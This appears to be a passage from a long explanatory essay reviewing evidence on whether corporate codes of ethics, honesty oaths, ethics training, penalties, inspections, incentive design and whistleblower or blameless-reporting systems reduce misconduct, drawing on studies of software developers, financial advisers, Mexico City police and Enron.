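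*Toward Effective Codes* (Kaptein, 2011) again found that the existence of a code explained very little of the differences in the unethical behaviour that people observed. Kaptein added the code's content, how often and how well the company communicated it, and how far senior and local managers made it part of the organisation's work. Together these factors explained 32 per cent of the differences. He also found that codes backfire under some conditions. Most of the added factors concern what managers do, so a company can't obtain them by copying another company's code.

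Some practitioners are more confident. According to Compliance Week, a 2020 survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners linked codes of conduct to larger reductions in the cost and duration of frauds than any other control. But a company with a code usually also has auditors and a compliance department, and a survey of frauds can't easily separate their effects. Webley and Werner (2008) are more cautious. In *Corporate codes of ethics*, which draws on work with large companies, they note that most such companies already had a code, yet reports of malpractice among some of them did not seem to be falling.

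### A code for software developers

Experiments can avoid the problem that careful companies may be more likely to have codes, because the researcher decides at random who sees one. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body for computing. They recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 American developers with at least five years' experience.

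Each participant imagined joining a company as its lead developer. About half were told that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The rest were told that it was based on the ACM code, saw a short version of the code and could open the full text. Everyone then decided what to do in 11 situations involving issues such as collecting users' data, reporting a problem and being honest with a customer. Most of the situations were based on dilemmas that developers had described on an online forum.

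The code made no significant difference to any of the 11 decisions, among either students or professionals. One situation resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which engineers wrote software that recognised an official test and reduced a car's pollution only during the test. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who saw the code (43 per cent) were willing to write such software, compared with 21 of the 56 who did not see it (38 per cent).

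The experiment could have missed a moderate effect. With groups of this size, the code would have had to cut the willing share from 38 per cent to about 14 for the experiment to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change, and correcting for testing 11 situations made detection harder still. The comparison group had also heard that the company had strong ethical standards, so the experiment compared a detailed code with a general statement of good intentions, and both might have had some effect. The imaginary company punished nobody, so the experiment tested the effect of information and reminders without enforcement.

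McNamara and colleagues noticed that awareness of the Volkswagen scandal did seem to matter. None of the 19 students who mentioned it would have written the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44. They suggest that developers may behave better if they can connect a decision with a well-known case and its consequences. However, the study did not randomly assign students to learn about the scandal, and those who follow such news may already have been more concerned about ethics.

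### Moral reminders

For years the best-known evidence that a simple reminder can reduce cheating was an experiment that Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely published in 2008. Participants had four minutes to search grids of numbers for pairs that added up to ten. Two people, chosen at random, would receive $10 for each grid they had solved. Some participants handed in their grids, while others kept them and only reported a score, so they could exaggerate without being caught. Before the task, half of each group tried to recall the Ten Commandments and half tried to recall ten books they had read at school.

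Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)* (2018), following a plan that they had published in advance and the original researchers had approved. Their main analysis covered 4,674 students at 19 laboratories, while the original experiment had 229 participants.

| Grids solved, on average | Could exaggerate | Could not exaggerate |
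|---|---|---|
| Original, recalled books | 4.22 | 3.06 |
| Original, recalled Commandments | 2.77 | 3.12 |
| Replication, recalled books | 3.35 | 3.24 |
| Replication, recalled Commandments | 3.55 | 3.20 |

In the original experiment, recalling the Commandments seemed to eliminate cheating. In the replication, people who could exaggerate their scores reported slightly more solved grids after recalling the Commandments than after recalling books. The estimated difference was 0.11 grids, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.31, so the reminder may well have had no effect. None of the 19 laboratories found a significant reduction, and the results did not depend significantly on how religious the students were.

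There was little cheating to prevent in the replication, though. Students who recalled books reported solving only about 0.15 more grids when they could exaggerate than when they couldn't, compared with 1.16 in the original study. The replication is strong evidence that the original effect isn't reliable. It is weaker evidence about workplaces where many people cheat, because even a good reminder can't reduce cheating much where nearly everyone is already honest.

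### Signing at the top

In a second famous study, published in 2012, Lisa Shu, Mazar, Ariely and two colleagues reported that people were more honest if they signed a declaration of truthfulness at the top of a form, before filling it in, than if they signed at the bottom. Their evidence was two laboratory experiments, with 161 participants in total, and a field study of 13,488 customers of a car insurer, who had an incentive to understate how far they had driven. Customers who signed first reported about 2,400 more miles. Governments in several countries spent time and money putting the idea into practice.

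Kristal, Whillans and colleagues (2020), in *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty*, failed to find that signing first reduced dishonesty in six studies with 5,794 participants. All five researchers who wrote the 2012 paper took part. The last study repeated one of the original laboratory experiments with 1,235 people instead of 101. About 56 per cent of those who signed at the end cheated, so there was ample room for a reduction, but signing first did not produce one.

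The researchers also re-examined the insurance data and found that, before the study began, odometer readings averaged about 75,000 miles in one group and 60,000 in the other. Random assignment of more than 13,000 customers would almost never produce such a gap. In August 2021 Data Colada, a blog on research methods, published evidence that someone had fabricated the insurance data. The journal retracted the paper the following month, as Mazar records on Many Co-Authors (2023), a website where researchers account for the data in papers they wrote with Francesca Gino, who co-wrote the retracted paper.

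Kristal and colleagues stress that they tested only where on the form people sign. A company that asks staff to sign its code wants to know whether a promise works better than none. *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*, a 2025 study led by Janis Zickfeld, tested this. A group of 44 researchers proposed, evaluated and chose 21 oaths, and 21,506 people in Britain and the United States then played an online game in which they earned money by sorting numbers, reported their income and paid tax only on what they reported.

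According to IESE Business School's *Honesty oaths can help companies curb dishonest behavior* (2025), oaths raised the share of income that people declared by an average of 3.9 percentage points. Ten of the 21 oaths had a significant effect. The most effective one raised the share by 8.5 points and referred to the exact task the person was about to do, reporting their income correctly. The next most effective stated that misreporting was forbidden. Oaths that appealed to morality or responsibility towards others had surprisingly little effect.

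So a commitment can work if it is specific. Asking employees to confirm "I drove these miles for work" on each expense claim would resemble the successful oath much more than having them sign a 60-page code once a year. But people in the game had only small sums at stake and no boss who wanted them to lie. An oath may help much less at a bank where someone could lose their job over an honest sales report.

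### Codes kept for show

Even a specific, readable code can't do much if nobody intends to use it. In a 1977 article, the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan explained why companies adopt rules without changing how they work, which is known as decoupling. Investors, regulators and the public expect a respectable company to have certain rules, and a company without them looks suspect. But following the rules may get in the way of the work, so the company can adopt them, leave the work as it was and not check too closely whether the two agree. This can happen without anyone planning to deceive, as when a legal department writes a code in good faith while the sales department carries on as before.

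Gary Weaver, Linda Treviño and Philip Cochran looked for this pattern in a 1999 study of ethics programmes at large American companies. They distinguished practices that are easy to separate from daily work, such as a written policy, from practices that are part of it, such as assessing ethical conduct in employees' appraisals. Outside pressure tended to produce only the easily separated practices. Companies were more likely to build ethics into daily work when senior managers were committed to it. The study surveyed companies only once, so it can't prove that the managers' commitment came first.

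American law adds to the outside pressure. *Recognizing the "Bad Barrel"* (2009) explains that a company may be criminally liable for what an employee does in the course of the job or for the company's benefit. Since 1991, federal sentencing guidelines have offered convicted organisations a smaller fine if they had an effective compliance programme, which must include written standards of conduct.

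The reduction can be large. A judge first sets a base fine, usually from the size of the gain or loss, and then calculates a culpability score, which starts at five points. For a score of five, the guidelines recommend a fine of one to two times the base. An effective programme takes off three points, and for a score of two the recommended range is 0.4 to 0.8 times the base. With a base fine of $10 million, the programme would reduce the recommended range from $10–20 million to $4–8 million.

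In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), the legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec argues that such incentives reward programmes that only look effective. A company knows whether its staff take the code seriously, but a judge or prosecutor mostly sees documents and attendance records. If a cheap programme that only looks effective reduces fines as much as one that works, many companies will choose the cheap one. Deterrence then weakens, because fines fall without a drop in misconduct. The consultant writing for OCEG suspected the same of the codes he found so hard to read, and thought the lawyers behind them had mainly wanted a document to use in the company's defence.

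The guidelines contain some protection against this. They also require monitoring, discipline and oversight by senior people, and since 2004 they have required organisations to promote a culture of ethical conduct. Judges have very rarely granted the reduction. But this doesn't refute Krawiec, because prosecutors also consider compliance programmes when they decide whether to charge a company, and companies that avoid charges this way don't appear in the sentencing figures.

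### Enron's exception

Enron had a detailed code of ethics, and its directors knew what was in it. The code barred officers from having a financial interest in a business that dealt with Enron, unless top management decided the arrangement would not harm the company. In 1999 the chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, proposed to run private investment partnerships that would buy assets from Enron. The board approved an exception for one partnership in June and another in October.

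Fastow was now responsible for Enron's finances while also profiting from the other side of its deals. A board committee later found that he had made more than $30 million from the partnerships, which helped Enron hide losses and debts. The directors had ordered extra reviews of the transactions to protect the company, but the committee concluded that these controls were inadequate and that managers and directors had carried them out poorly.

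Enron's directors openly used the code's own procedure for exceptions, whereas in ordinary decoupling people quietly ignore a rule. The code made clear to everyone involved that there was a conflict of interest and that it needed approval. It failed because the board was willing to give that approval to a senior executive who expected to gain from it. Sims and Brinkmann, whose study of Enron is among the 79 that Kaptein and Schwartz reviewed, concluded that culture matters more than codes. One notorious case can't establish that in general, but it does show that a prohibition gives little protection if the board will lift it for the people best placed to abuse it.

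Congress responded with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which requires public companies to disclose whether they have a code of ethics for their senior financial officers and, if they don't, to explain why. Boards can still grant waivers like Fastow's, but companies must promptly announce any waiver.

### When other people rely on the code

A code that a company adopts only for show may still have effects the company didn't intend. The company hires compliance officers, and some of them take the job seriously. An engineer who doesn't want to falsify a test can refuse by citing the company's own rule, which is easier than telling her manager that he is dishonest. McNamara and colleagues list this kind of reason to refuse among the benefits that earlier writers claimed for codes. The same could happen with a frontier safety framework that an AI company published mainly to reassure the public.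 This reply to the critics is plausible, but it rests more on individual cases than on systematic evidence. A code can also have the opposite effect if employees see it as a way for managers to shift blame onto them.

In 2010 the board of Hewlett-Packard, an American technology company, investigated a sexual harassment complaint against the chief executive, Mark Hurd. The directors concluded that he had not broken the harassment policy but had violated the company's standards of business conduct, partly through inaccurate expense reports, and he resigned. The code gave the board grounds to remove the most powerful person in the company, although directors who wanted to keep him could have interpreted it more leniently.

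Shareholders then sued, arguing that Hewlett-Packard had misled them by publishing high ethical standards that its chief executive was breaking. A federal appeals court rejected the suit in 2017 because it regarded the code as a statement of aspirations rather than a factual claim about how executives behaved. Other American courts have allowed similar suits when a company's statements were more concrete. Companies therefore have a legal reason to keep their codes vague, even though the experiments on oaths suggest that employees respond best to specific wording.

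## Does ethics training change behaviour?

Companies that adopt a code of ethics often add training, which may be a talk by an outside speaker, an online course with a quiz, or preparation for a licensing exam. Critics suspect that much of this training, like many codes, exists for show.

Some ethics training seems to change conduct. American financial advisers who passed an exam with more questions on rules and ethics were a quarter less likely to commit misconduct later. A three-day course led police officers in Mexico City to treat people somewhat better. But both effects seemed weaker where working conditions were less favourable, and a review of business ethics courses found very little benefit overall.

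### Knowledge, judgement, intention and conduct

Ethics training can improve what people know, what they say is right, what they intend to do and what they do. Studies often fail to separate these outcomes, although a course can improve one without improving the next. For example, a bank's advisers might learn that they must tell clients how much commission they earn on a product, but still not tell them.

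| Outcome | What an adviser does after the course | Why the gain may go no further |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | States the rule correctly in a quiz | She doesn't notice that it applies to an unusual product |
| Stated judgement | Reads about an adviser who kept quiet and says he was wrong | She thinks her own case is different |
| Intention | Says that she would tell the client | She didn't imagine her manager waiting for the sale |
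| Conduct | Tells a real client who might then walk away | She may stop doing so after losing a few sales |

Small losses at each step between learning a rule and following it can add up. As an invented example, suppose a course teaches a disclosure rule to 40 of every 100 advisers who didn't know it. Of those 40, 32 recognise a breach when they read about one, 24 intend to follow the rule, and 12 follow it when it could lose them a sale. A quiz on the rule would show a gain of 40 percentage points, but only 12 more advisers in 100 would make the disclosure when a sale was at risk.

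Conduct can also improve without the other outcomes. An adviser who thinks the rule is pointless may still obey it because she expects someone to check. To find out whether its training reduced misconduct, a company therefore has to measure misconduct.

Measuring whether training changes behaviour is harder than testing knowledge with a quiz, partly because training can affect the measurement. Employees who have just learned what counts as a conflict of interest may report more conflicts, so reports can rise while conduct is improving.

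### Courses in business ethics

SIOP, the American society for industrial and organisational psychologists, points out that ethics courses have different aims. Some teach rules, while others explain how an organisation's culture can lead people into misconduct. Researchers might therefore judge a course by its effect on awareness, moral reasoning or behaviour.

*A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Business Ethics Instruction* (Waples et al., 2009) pooled the results of 25 programmes and found a minimal effect overall on ethical perceptions, awareness and behaviour. Awareness is close to knowledge, and perceptions are close to stated judgement, so this average combines at least three of the four outcomes. A course could therefore have taught the rules well without changing conduct, and the average would not show it. Results varied with the outcome measured, the course content and the teaching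 method.

Later reviews tried to identify which courses work better. Advice published by the University of Calgary (2020) recommends expert instructors because trainers with above-average expertise taught moral behaviour more effectively. However, organisations that pay for experts may also take ethics more seriously in other ways, which could explain some of the difference. The advice also reports that professional students benefited more than undergraduates. It cites two meta-analyses, *What is Working, What is Not, and What We Need to Know* (Medeiros, Watts and colleagues, 2017), on business ethics instruction, and *Are Ethics Training Programs Improving?* (Watts, Medeiros and colleagues, 2017), on ethics teaching for scientists.

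### One session at a bank

Warren, Gaspar and Laufer (2015), in *Is Formal Ethics Training Merely Cosmetic?*, studied a bank's employees before and after a single session of formal ethics training was introduced. Two years later, the employees observed less unethical behaviour and had stronger intentions to behave ethically. They also had more confidence in how the bank managed ethics, and the bank's norms seemed to have improved.

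Employees also attached more importance to the bank's official values after the session, but this gain disappeared after the second year. The result contradicts an older theory that training improves conduct permanently only if employees absorb the organisation's values. Perhaps the session worked by showing employees what their colleagues would and wouldn't accept, which they could remember without caring more about the bank's values.

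The effects lasted two years, which a brief burst of enthusiasm can't easily explain, so the study seriously challenges the view that a single session is always a waste of time. But its evidence on conduct comes from what employees said they had seen. The real improvement was larger than the measured one if the session taught them to recognise more misconduct, and smaller if it taught them which answers the bank wanted.

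Comparing one bank at different times has the same weakness as the Schiphol airport comparison, because new managers or other parts of the ethics programme could have contributed to the improvement.

### More ethics in the exam

A study can avoid some of these problems by using official records and a change that employers didn't choose. In *Can ethics be taught?*, Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter (2020) used a change in the US qualifying exam for investment advisers. In 2010 the exam's designers moved some marks from rules and ethics to technical subjects such as market theory and financial ratios. According to MIT Sloan's summary of the research, *Can ethics be taught?* (2019), the share of marks for rules and ethics fell from 80 to 50 per cent. The rules and ethics part covered permitted forms of pay, what advisers must disclose and which business practices are forbidden.

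The researchers had data on nearly 1.2 million advisers and other financial representatives between 2007 and 2017. They compared advisers who worked for the same employer in the same place and year but had passed different versions of the exam. Those who had passed the older version, which covered more ethics, were a quarter less likely to commit misconduct.

The newer exam was therefore associated with about a one-third higher risk (1 / 0.75 = 1.33). The study of merged branches found an effect of similar size for new colleagues with a record of misconduct. The absolute difference is much smaller because most advisers never get a complaint. If 20 of every 1,000 advisers with the newer exam offended over some period, we would expect about 15 of every 1,000 with the older one to offend.

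Kowaleski and colleagues conclude that studying for the older exam changed what advisers regarded as acceptable. The older exam was associated with less fraud, theft and deception, which advisers would have known were wrong without studying for it. Some advisers may also have avoided offences because they knew the rules better. The researchers concluded that differences in the kinds of people the two versions of the exam let into the profession couldn't explain the whole effect.

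The exam had the strongest effect on the least experienced advisers and on those with no misconduct before they took it. It had the least effect, or none, on advisers who had already offended or had worked in the industry for several years. It also made less difference at firms where misconduct was common. New advisers at these firms may learn from colleagues, soon after passing the exam, which rules are ignored.

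Training may also have influenced where people worked. Advisers who had passed the older exam were more likely to leave an employer when misconduct there rose sharply, and their departures predicted further scandals. Good training could therefore make a bad firm worse, because the firm loses some of the people who might have objected. The advisers who leave are still better off, and perhaps their clients are too.

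This is the best evidence that teaching ethics reduces misconduct by people in business, but it has limits. The two groups of advisers passed the exam in different years, so some began their careers before the financial crisis and others after it, and comparing people with similar experience may not remove every effect of that difference. The records also include only detected misconduct. Every adviser studied some ethics to pass the exam, which their job depended on, so the study doesn't show whether company seminars that staff cannot fail have any effect.

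### Actors and police officers in Mexico City

Large police forces have enough staff to run experiments in which only some officers receive training. Many of these experiments test training in procedural justice, which means making decisions in a way that people regard as fair, whatever the outcome. Officers learn to stay neutral, show respect, explain their decisions and let people speak. The subject is narrower than business ethics, but police officers, like loan officers and nurses, have to use discretion in difficult dealings with the public.

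Canales, Santini and colleagues (*Shaping Police Officer Mindsets and Behaviors*, 2025) ran one of these experiments with 1,854 officers in Mexico City. They matched 60 police sectors in pairs and randomly chose one sector from each pair for training. Officers in the chosen sectors attended a three-day course in groups of 20 or fewer, where they practised the principles in role plays and gave one another feedback. They also took home a pocket card and received a weekly text message for five weeks.

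Many officers believed that outsiders didn't understand their work, and a pilot had shown that the trainers first needed to win the officers' trust. So the trainers spent the first third of the course letting officers talk about their frustrations with the public.

To measure conduct, the researchers hired actors and sent them to 488 officers three to twelve months after the course. In one scene, an actor complained that someone was walking around suspiciously and photographing cars and houses. In the other, an actor accused a transgender woman of indecent exposure. The officers didn't know the encounter was a test until the researchers had finished evaluating it, and the actors didn't know who had taken the course. Hidden devices recorded the encounters for observers to rate.

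| Measure | Difference between trained and untrained officers | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Attitudes to fair treatment, in a survey about 80 days after the course on average | 4.8% higher | 0.38 |
| Fair treatment of the actors | 4.1% higher | 0.21 |
| Negative conduct towards the actors, such as mocking or intimidating them | 24.7% lower | 0.25 |

The percentages aren't comparable because the scales differ, but measured in standard deviations, conduct appears to have changed by a little over half as much as attitudes. We would expect this sort of difference between what people say and what they do. The main result on conduct was also less certain than the one on attitudes. It was significant at the 5 per cent level (p = 0.037), but adjusting for differences between sectors in crime, population and other characteristics raised the p-value to about 0.11.

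Officers in high-crime sectors changed their attitudes, but the researchers found no effect on how these officers treated the actors. Behaviour improved in sectors with less crime. Being fair takes time and effort, and officers in dangerous places may have less of both to spare, or may fear losing control of the situation. Only officers who already had a more helpful attitude towards the community seemed to behave better.

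Canales and colleagues treat these comparisons between groups as exploratory. They checked 14 characteristics, so even if none of them mattered, we would expect 0.7 to look significant by chance at the 5 per cent level. They also avoided places where the encounters might put anyone at risk, so they didn't test the training in the most dangerous conditions.

### Other police trials

*Reforming the Police Through Procedural Justice Training* describes another randomised trial, at crime hot spots in several American cities. Officers who received the training knew more about procedural justice, behaved more fairly in the field and made many fewer arrests than officers in the comparison group. Crime in their hot spots fell by 14 per cent relative to the others. Residents there were less likely to think that the police harassed people or used unnecessary force, but they did not rate the police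 as significantly fairer or more legitimate.

Results from Chicago are less clear. Wood, Tyler and Papachristos (2020), in *Procedural justice training reduces police use of force and complaints against officers*, studied the introduction of a large training programme in the city's police department. They found large, statistically significant reductions in the use of force, in complaints and in the complaints that investigators upheld.

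Nine months later, Wood, Tyler and colleagues (2021) corrected their results in *Revised findings*, because a subtle statistical problem had inflated the original estimates. Most of the corrected estimates still suggested a meaningful improvement, but they were so uncertain that the true effect could be zero or very small. The researchers now regard the data as suggestive evidence that training reduced the use of force. They found no statistically significant evidence that it reduced complaints.

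After the correction, the Chicago data are compatible with both no effect and a useful one, so they don't prove that training reduces misconduct. Officers' use of force and the complaints against them matter more than how politely officers treat an actor, but they are harder to study because many other things affect them.

Training may change behaviour less in companies than these police studies suggest. A police force loses nothing when an officer is polite, and the Mexico City course presented fairness as a way to make officers' work easier and safer. But an adviser who tells a client about a high commission may lose the sale and cost her employer revenue.

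### When training makes excuses easier

Training can also have unwanted effects. *Testing an active intervention to deter researchers' use of questionable research practices* describes an attempt to improve individual scientists' awareness and compliance, and so discourage practices such as leaving out inconvenient data. The results did not support the main hypothesis. If anything, the intervention seemed to encourage participants to rationalise such practices. The paper also cites evidence that research ethics training can make people overconfident about their own ethics and their ability to handle problems.

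A company could easily miss this effect, because an employee who has completed a course may feel more certain of his judgement and so ask for advice less often, even as his quiz score and satisfaction with the course go up. The study's conclusion suggests that reforming research institutions might work better than further attempts to change individual researchers, although the trial didn't test any such reforms.

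### What useful training has in common

**Timing** seems to matter, since the exam had the most effect on people who were new to the industry. Companies therefore have good reason to train newcomers before their colleagues can teach them bad habits. But the Mexico City course changed how officers treated people, even though they had served for an average of 12 years. Experienced staff may need more than exam questions, such as practice and a chance to argue with the trainer. The course's effect on attitudes was about the same whether officers answered the survey two months afterward or more than six.

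**Specific rules** give people something they can apply. The adviser exam asked about permitted pay and disclosure, and the Mexican officers practised what to say in situations they would meet on patrol. The experiment on honesty oaths also suggests that specificity helps. But neither the exam study nor the police trials compared specific and general teaching on the same subject, so we can't tell how much specificity contributed to their success.

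**Support from supervisors** may also help. In Mexico City, managers took the same course as officers, with an extra hour a day on leadership. Because managers were busy, about half of the trained officers answered the final survey before any of their managers had attended. The effect on attitudes appeared larger among officers with a trained manager, but the difference was imprecise and the researchers hadn't randomised the order in which managers attended. Every manager had taken the course by the time the actors went out, so the improvement in conduct is evidence for training officers and managers together. It might have been smaller if only the officers had attended.

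**The demands of the job** can cancel out what a course teaches. This would explain why the exam mattered less at firms where misconduct was common. At the invented bank, an adviser might learn about disclosure on Monday and see on Friday that a colleague who didn't disclose his commission tops the sales table. If the manager then praises that colleague, everyone in the room learns that sales matter more than disclosure. A second course won't change this unless the bank also changes what it rewards.

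Instead of training everyone, a company could make one manager responsible for reducing misconduct, with the authority to investigate complaints and correct their causes. None of the studies above compared the two approaches, but a large bank could do so by randomly assigning each branch to receive training, a manager responsible for the number of mis-sold products, both, or neither. Inspectors who didn't know which group a branch was in could then check a random sample of its sales over the next two years. If the branches with both improved by more than the sum of the two separate effects, it would suggest training works better when someone is responsible for putting it into practice.

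## Which changes to structure and culture reduce misconduct?

Making one manager responsible for misconduct helps only if she can change something that causes it. She might lower a sales target, check more of her staff's work, make it safer to report problems or let an outsider inspect her branch. These remedies all follow from the structural explanation, but a company can diagnose a problem correctly and still choose a remedy that doesn't work. Structural remedies therefore need the same kind of evidence as new leaders, codes and training.

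Some of the evidence is discouraging. Studies of law enforcement against companies provide only weak evidence that combining several measures works. Small penalties can make people less cooperative than no penalty, and police officers have sometimes responded to outside scrutiny by avoiding work rather than improving it. British rules make named bank managers responsible for particular areas. Most of those managers believe the rules improved behaviour, but regulators have little direct evidence that misconduct fell.

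### Laws, punishments and inspections

The broadest evidence comes from *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), which pooled 80 results from 58 studies of how to deter corporate crime. It covered laws, punishments such as fines, regulatory policies such as inspections, and combinations of these. Among the single measures, only regulatory policy significantly reduced offending by companies, and that result depended on the type of study. Combined measures had a consistent, significant effect on both individuals and companies.

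*Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014), an earlier version of the review, gives averages for each measure. The table shows the results of studies that compared companies at a single point in time. Positive numbers mean less crime, and brackets contain 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Measure | Average correlation | Average difference between groups, in standard deviations |
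|---|---|---|
| Laws | Not reported | 0.02 (just below 0 to 0.04) |
| Punishments | 0.08 (−0.02 to 0.18) | 0.20 (−1.10 to 1.50) |
| Regulatory policy | −0.06 (−0.18 to 0.06) | 0.87 (0.44 to 1.30) |
| Several kinds of measure together | 0.11 (0.01 to 0.22) | Not reported |

The results don't establish that combining measures works better than punishment alone. The average correlation for combined measures, 0.11, is hardly larger than the 0.08 for punishment alone. Chance could easily explain that gap, even though one interval excludes zero and the other just includes it. A correlation of 0.11 also accounts for only about 1 per cent of the differences in offending between companies.

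The two results for regulatory policy contradict each other. One possible reason is that regulators inspect companies they already suspect, which would make inspections look useless or even harmful in a simple correlation. Studies that followed companies or places over time would help with this problem, but there were very few, and none of their averages for laws, punishments or inspections was significant at the 5 per cent level. Less rigorous studies tended to find more deterrence.

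Experts disagree about how far to trust the review. The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, which rates such work, has high confidence in the version by Simpson and colleagues but low confidence in the later article by Schell-Busey and colleagues. Some of the reviewers later argued in *Using meta-analysis under conditions of definitional ambiguity* (Rorie, Alper and colleagues, 2018) that pooling studies is problematic in a field where researchers define their subject so loosely. An average across studies of price fixing, pollution and unsafe factories may not describe any of them well.

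Schell-Busey and colleagues recommend consistent inspections that also educate the industry. An experiment in India suggests that more frequent inspections may not be enough. A state environmental regulator raised inspections to the prescribed minimum at randomly chosen industrial plants. These plants became more than twice as likely as the others to receive an inspection and a citation for breaking pollution standards. But the regulator was no more likely to catch extreme polluters, whose emissions were at least five times the limit, or to impose costly penalties. The plants complied only slightly more often. If owners noticed that a citation rarely cost them much, they had little reason to buy cleaner equipment.

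The review covers only what governments and regulators do, and it excludes offences that people commit mainly for themselves. It therefore provides little information about embezzlement, or about the bonuses, hotlines and supervisors that a company can change on its own.

### When a weak penalty is worse than none

Fining staff a small amount for breaking a rule may be worse than not fining them at all. In two studies of dilemmas in which people had to choose whether to cooperate, Tenbrunsel and Messick (1999), in *Sanctioning systems, decision frames, and cooperation*, found that people cooperated less under a weak system of surveillance and sanctions than under no system. The second study suggested that this was because sanctions led people to see the choice as a business decision rather than an ethical one.

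Tenbrunsel and Messick propose that a sanction works in two steps. First, it affects whether people see a decision as a business decision or an ethical one. Then people who see it as a business decision consider how strong the sanction is, while people who see it as an ethical decision may not. A third study supported the second step.

The invented figures below show how this could happen among 100 managers deciding whether to report a chemical spill.

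| | No fine | Small fine | Large fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| See an ethical decision | 70 | 30 | 30 |
| Of these, report the spill | 63 | 27 | 27 |
| See a business decision | 30 | 70 | 70 |
| Of these, report the spill | 3 | 14 | 63 |
| Total who report it | 66 | 41 | 90 |

The small fine raises the share of business-minded managers who report the spill from 10 to 20 per cent. But it also leads 40 managers who would have thought about the river to compare the fine with the cost of the clean-up instead. The large fine also leads them to make this comparison, but it makes reporting the cheaper option.

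Aquino, Gazzale and Jacobson also found that adding punishment can reduce cooperation, using games in which one person offers a wage and another decides how much effort to give in return. The harm disappeared when the punishment was more powerful. People offered lower wages once they could punish, and many didn't set the punishment so that high effort was worthwhile. The researchers found little evidence of spite. According to *Fighting Noncooperative Behavior in Organizations*, punishing selfish behaviour can also undermine people's trust that others want to cooperate anyway.

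None of these experiments involved a real employer or a real crime, so a company can't use them to work out how large a penalty has to be. But they are a reason to check whether its penalties are large enough to deter misconduct. Suppose an adviser gains £1,000 from a dishonest sale, and the company fines offenders £10,000 but catches only 2 per cent of them. The expected penalty is £200, so the sale is still profitable. The company could raise the fine to more than £50,000, which few advisers could afford, or check more sales. If it caught 15 per cent of offenders, the expected penalty would be £1,500 with the existing fine.

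The prospect of colleagues finding out may deter misconduct as much as legal penalties do. In a survey about environmental offences, participants read short scenarios and estimated whether they would take part. Credible legal penalties had a large effect on their answers, and so did the prospect that people who mattered to them at the firm would find out.

### Targets, pay and supervisors

Companies can also reduce what people gain from misconduct, for example by paying for each sale instead of for reaching a target. Suppose an adviser receives a £2,000 bonus if she makes 50 sales in a quarter. When she has made 49, one false sale is worth £2,000. If the company paid her £40 a sale, she would still earn £2,000 for 50 sales, but a false sale would be worth only £40. The students in the word game lied most often when they were one word short, so removing the threshold should remove the greatest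 temptation.

The new scheme has a weakness too, because it rewards every false sale, including those by advisers who would never have come near 50. The company could hold the money back until customers have had time to complain, and cancel it if they do. It could also check how many people reach a target honestly. If it finds that a sales target is as hard as the nine-word goal was, it should expect some of those who can't reach it to invent sales.

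However, the word game doesn't show whether staff who have already learned to cheat will stop when the company removes the target. Wells Fargo abolished its branch targets, but new leaders and the asset cap followed, so its case can't answer the question either.

A supervisor can also keep pressing staff to meet a target after the company has abolished it. If she asks about sales every morning and mentions honest advice once a year, her staff know that sales matter more to her. In SF Magazine, two professors of business ethics argue that companies expect too little of such managers. Companies often ask them only whether their staff have completed the required training, and penalise them only after a major scandal or a consistent pattern of violations. The professors have advised dozens of large companies and admit that their own efforts, and those of many others, have failed to reduce misconduct.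 They recommend, among other things, holding line managers more accountable and regularly reviewing incentives, but they base this advice on experience rather than trials.

Their advice fits the survey by Mayer and colleagues, in which units with more ethical leaders had less misconduct. But a supervisor has to do more than ask about problems, as the engineers' silence during Columbia's last flight showed. Staff probably learn more from what happens to the first person who brings bad news. If the supervisor thanks that person and delays the work, others have a reason to speak up next time.

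### Protecting and rewarding whistleblowers

A whistleblower can get information past managers who would otherwise summarise, soften or withhold it. Many companies promise not to retaliate against whistleblowers. But according to professors in SF Magazine, employees often doubt these promises because they know there are many subtle ways to punish someone. A manager can leave a whistleblower out of meetings or assign them the worst clients without ever mentioning the report.

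Another approach is to reward whistleblowers. The American securities regulator pays them between 10 and 30 per cent of the money it collects when their information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. If it collects $5 million, the whistleblower receives between $500,000 and $1.5 million, which could make up for a lost career. A reward also gives accomplices a reason to report one another. But it might tempt some employees to go straight to the regulator when telling the company would have stopped the problem sooner, or even to wait until the fraud is larger.

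As with training, the number of reports is a poor measure of success, because it depends on staff's willingness to report as well as on the amount of misconduct. Suppose a company has 100 violations in a year and staff report 10 per cent of them. The next year it has 60, but staff trust the hotline more and report 30 per cent. Reports have risen from 10 to 18 while misconduct has fallen by 40 per cent. A director who took the rise as a sign of failure might close a hotline that was working. The company needs a measure that doesn't depend on willingness to report, such as an audit of a random sample of sales.

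### Reporting mistakes without blame

Aviation encourages people to report their own mistakes as well as other people's. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential reporting system on behalf of the FAA. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others describe what went wrong, and NASA removes their names before it shares the lessons. If a pilot broke a rule unintentionally and sends in a report within ten days, the FAA will generally not fine her or suspend her licence. Pilots can trust NASA with these reports more easily because it has no power to punish them.

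The system is based on the idea that most mistakes have causes that will lead the next person to make the same mistake. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) summarises the view of Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of safety engineering, that operator error is a product of the environment in which it happens. Investigators who know how an accident ended can see what the operator should have done more easily than they can see why something else looked sensible at the time.

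Dobbe's example is a fatal crash in Florida in 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a lorry crossing the road. In its first statement, Tesla said that neither Autopilot nor the driver had detected the lorry's white side against a bright sky, and emphasised that drivers must stay attentive. The National Transportation Safety Board agreed that both drivers had made errors. But it also found that the car's design let drivers disengage from driving for long periods and rely too much on the system, a problem that blaming the driver alone would not have fixed.

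Commercial flying has become much safer since the 1970s, but aircraft, training and air traffic control have also improved, so we can't tell from the trend how much confidential reporting contributed. We can't tell from the reports either, because people choose whether to send them.

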